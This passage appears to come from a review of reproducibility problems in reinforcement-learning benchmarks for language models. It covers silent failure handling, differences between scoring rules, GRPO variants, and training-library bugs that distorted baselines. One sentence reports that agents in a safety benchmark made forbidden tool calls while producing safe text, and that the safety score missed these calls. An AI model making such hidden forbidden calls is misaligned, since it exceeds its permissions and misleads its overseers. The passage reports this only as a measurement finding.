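Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, read the code of 50 public repositories to see how they handle such cases. The repositories include RL training libraries, evaluation programs and benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools. None of the 50 reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. The most serious group, with 11 entries, silently lets failures distort the score. Another 31 drop failures without a visible count, and 9 record them only somewhere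 else. (One repository appears twice because its tests handle failures differently.)

The audit shows what the code does when something fails, but not how often failures happen, so it doesn't reveal how many published rankings are wrong. The repositories were also chosen deliberately, not at random.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the agent SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 problems, and another agent, Agentless, submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing solutions count as failures and by 13.3 if they don't.

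### Discrepancies in scoring rules

Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which two sets of rules give different results under the same label. Of these, 22 concern success rates, 9 costs or token counts, and 6 timing. In the best-known case, the model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on the knowledge test MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another.

The list is weaker evidence about scoring than one would expect from its 37 cases. Masters and colleagues classify only five as applying two rules to the same output. Four of those concern costs and token counts. The fifth compares SWE-agent with Agentless, but they submitted different solutions. So none of the 22 cases on success rates isolates the effect of the scoring rule.

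A separate experiment does. Masters and colleagues took stored outputs from several benchmarks and graded them again under different rules.

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | How the code runs and extracts answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | How the code runs and extracts answers | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rule or model as judge | 4.2 points |
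| τ-bench, tool use | Checking the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | Above-median result or gold medal | 20.9 points |

On τ-bench, the choice of grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The MLE-Bench difference is less surprising, because winning a gold medal is harder than beating the median. The scoring rules barely mattered for short answers and short programs, the kind of task used in most RL comparisons. They can matter a lot, though, when a model doesn't follow the answer format, as with Li's untrained 3B model.

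### Training code: evidence from other studies

The 50 repositories include training libraries, where a failure can affect what the model learns. In the verifiers library, a rollout whose reward program crashes gets a reward of 0, and that 0 enters the group's average. Suppose three of four rollouts are correct, but the reward program crashes on one of the correct ones. The rewards are then 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. The correct rollout that hit the crash gets an advantage of −0.5, so the update makes it less likely.

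Masters and colleagues read this code but trained no models with it. They cite other people's papers and bug reports as evidence that such details affect training, and they keep this evidence separate from the 37 discrepancies.

The name GRPO can refer to several different algorithms. TRL's configuration file offers five incompatible variants, by one count. Four are different loss functions, including those of GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The fifth is a separate setting that controls whether the probability ratio is computed per token or per response. Two papers that both trained "with GRPO in TRL" may therefore have used different algorithms, and a reader needs the exact settings to know.

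Another example comes from a public bug report on verl, which six users reproduced with Qwen3-4B. The training program added an empty pair of reasoning markers to the model's earlier turns, but the rollout engine did not. As a result, in conversations of about 40,000 tokens, the record of which tokens the model had written was off by tens of tokens, so the update could reward or penalize the wrong ones. Unlike the rounding problem that Qi and colleagues studied, this one arises because the two programs work on different text, so higher numerical precision can't fix it. The report doesn't compare algorithms, so the bug's effect on rankings is unknown.

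This second-hand evidence needs checking against the original papers. Masters and colleagues write that Dr. GRPO changed only the loss aggregation and scored 7.3 and 15.7 points higher than two other models on AIME 2024. In the original paper, the leads are 16.6 and 26.6 points, and the other models were trained with their own data and code.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Re-scoring can show that a published ranking lacks support, as it did for Open-RS3, but it can't establish which algorithm is better, because the released models also differ in training data and length of training. Often only the winning model has been released. Tu and colleagues measured 51.6% for the released DAPO model on AIME 2024, which confirms the published 50%, but their comparison doesn't include a GRPO run, so it can't confirm DAPO's lead over GRPO.

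The simplest remedy is to repeat the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 runs on small benchmarks, and found that averages varied much less with that many. The two re-tests agree, which suggests that this kind of standardization works. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds, the same number of attempts for trained and untrained models, and one benchmark that shows no sign of contamination. But repeated tests of one checkpoint don't measure variation between training runs. Repeated training measures it only if the seeds take effect, which they didn't in Li's first runs with oxRL.

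Masters and colleagues want researchers to publish a "rollout card" with each score, containing the full record of every run, including failures, the scoring rule, and a list of what that rule ignored. They tested the idea on existing public records. In one safety benchmark, 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text had also made forbidden tool calls, which the original safety score missed. This is good evidence that others can use stored rollouts to investigate new questions with little extra work. In the dispute over *Spurious Rewards*, stored rollouts could reveal grading errors, but testing a different prompt or temperature would require the trained model, so Chandak and colleagues ask for both the rollouts and the model.

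Neither remedy helps if a competing method was badly trained, since it will score low in any fair test until someone retrains it. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) did this in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* for a group of methods that mix supervised fine-tuning and RL in the same training process. Papers on these methods had reported that they beat the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

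Limozin and colleagues found that a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had weakened the supervised baseline. When the code split a batch into parts and kept the optimizer in CPU memory, only the first part's gradients reached the optimizer. Because of a smaller bug, OpenRLHF averaged the loss incorrectly. The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug affected only the supervised baseline.

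| Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of six tests |
|---|---|
| Both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate implementation in verl | 53.8 |

Each score averages three training runs. The match with verl is strong evidence that the fixes are correct. Poor settings had a similar effect in another paper. Its supervised baseline rose from 48.3% to 53.8% when Limozin and colleagues retrained it with a higher learning rate and other changes.

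With RL added, the corrected sequence averaged 57.0% on six math benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best of the mixed methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led the best mixed method by 43.7% to 21.5%. The order reversed on both backbones after the baseline was corrected. SRFT led on three tests outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%. SRFT's scores come from its own paper rather than a new test.

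A retrained model can also underperform the original. Limozin and colleagues trained LUFFY, one of the mixed methods, themselves and got an average of 46.3% on the six math benchmarks, below the published 50.1%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had tested the released LUFFY model on the same benchmarks, and their scores also average 50.1%. The published score therefore seems right and the retrained model too weak, although the corrected sequence scores at least 6.9 points higher than either version.
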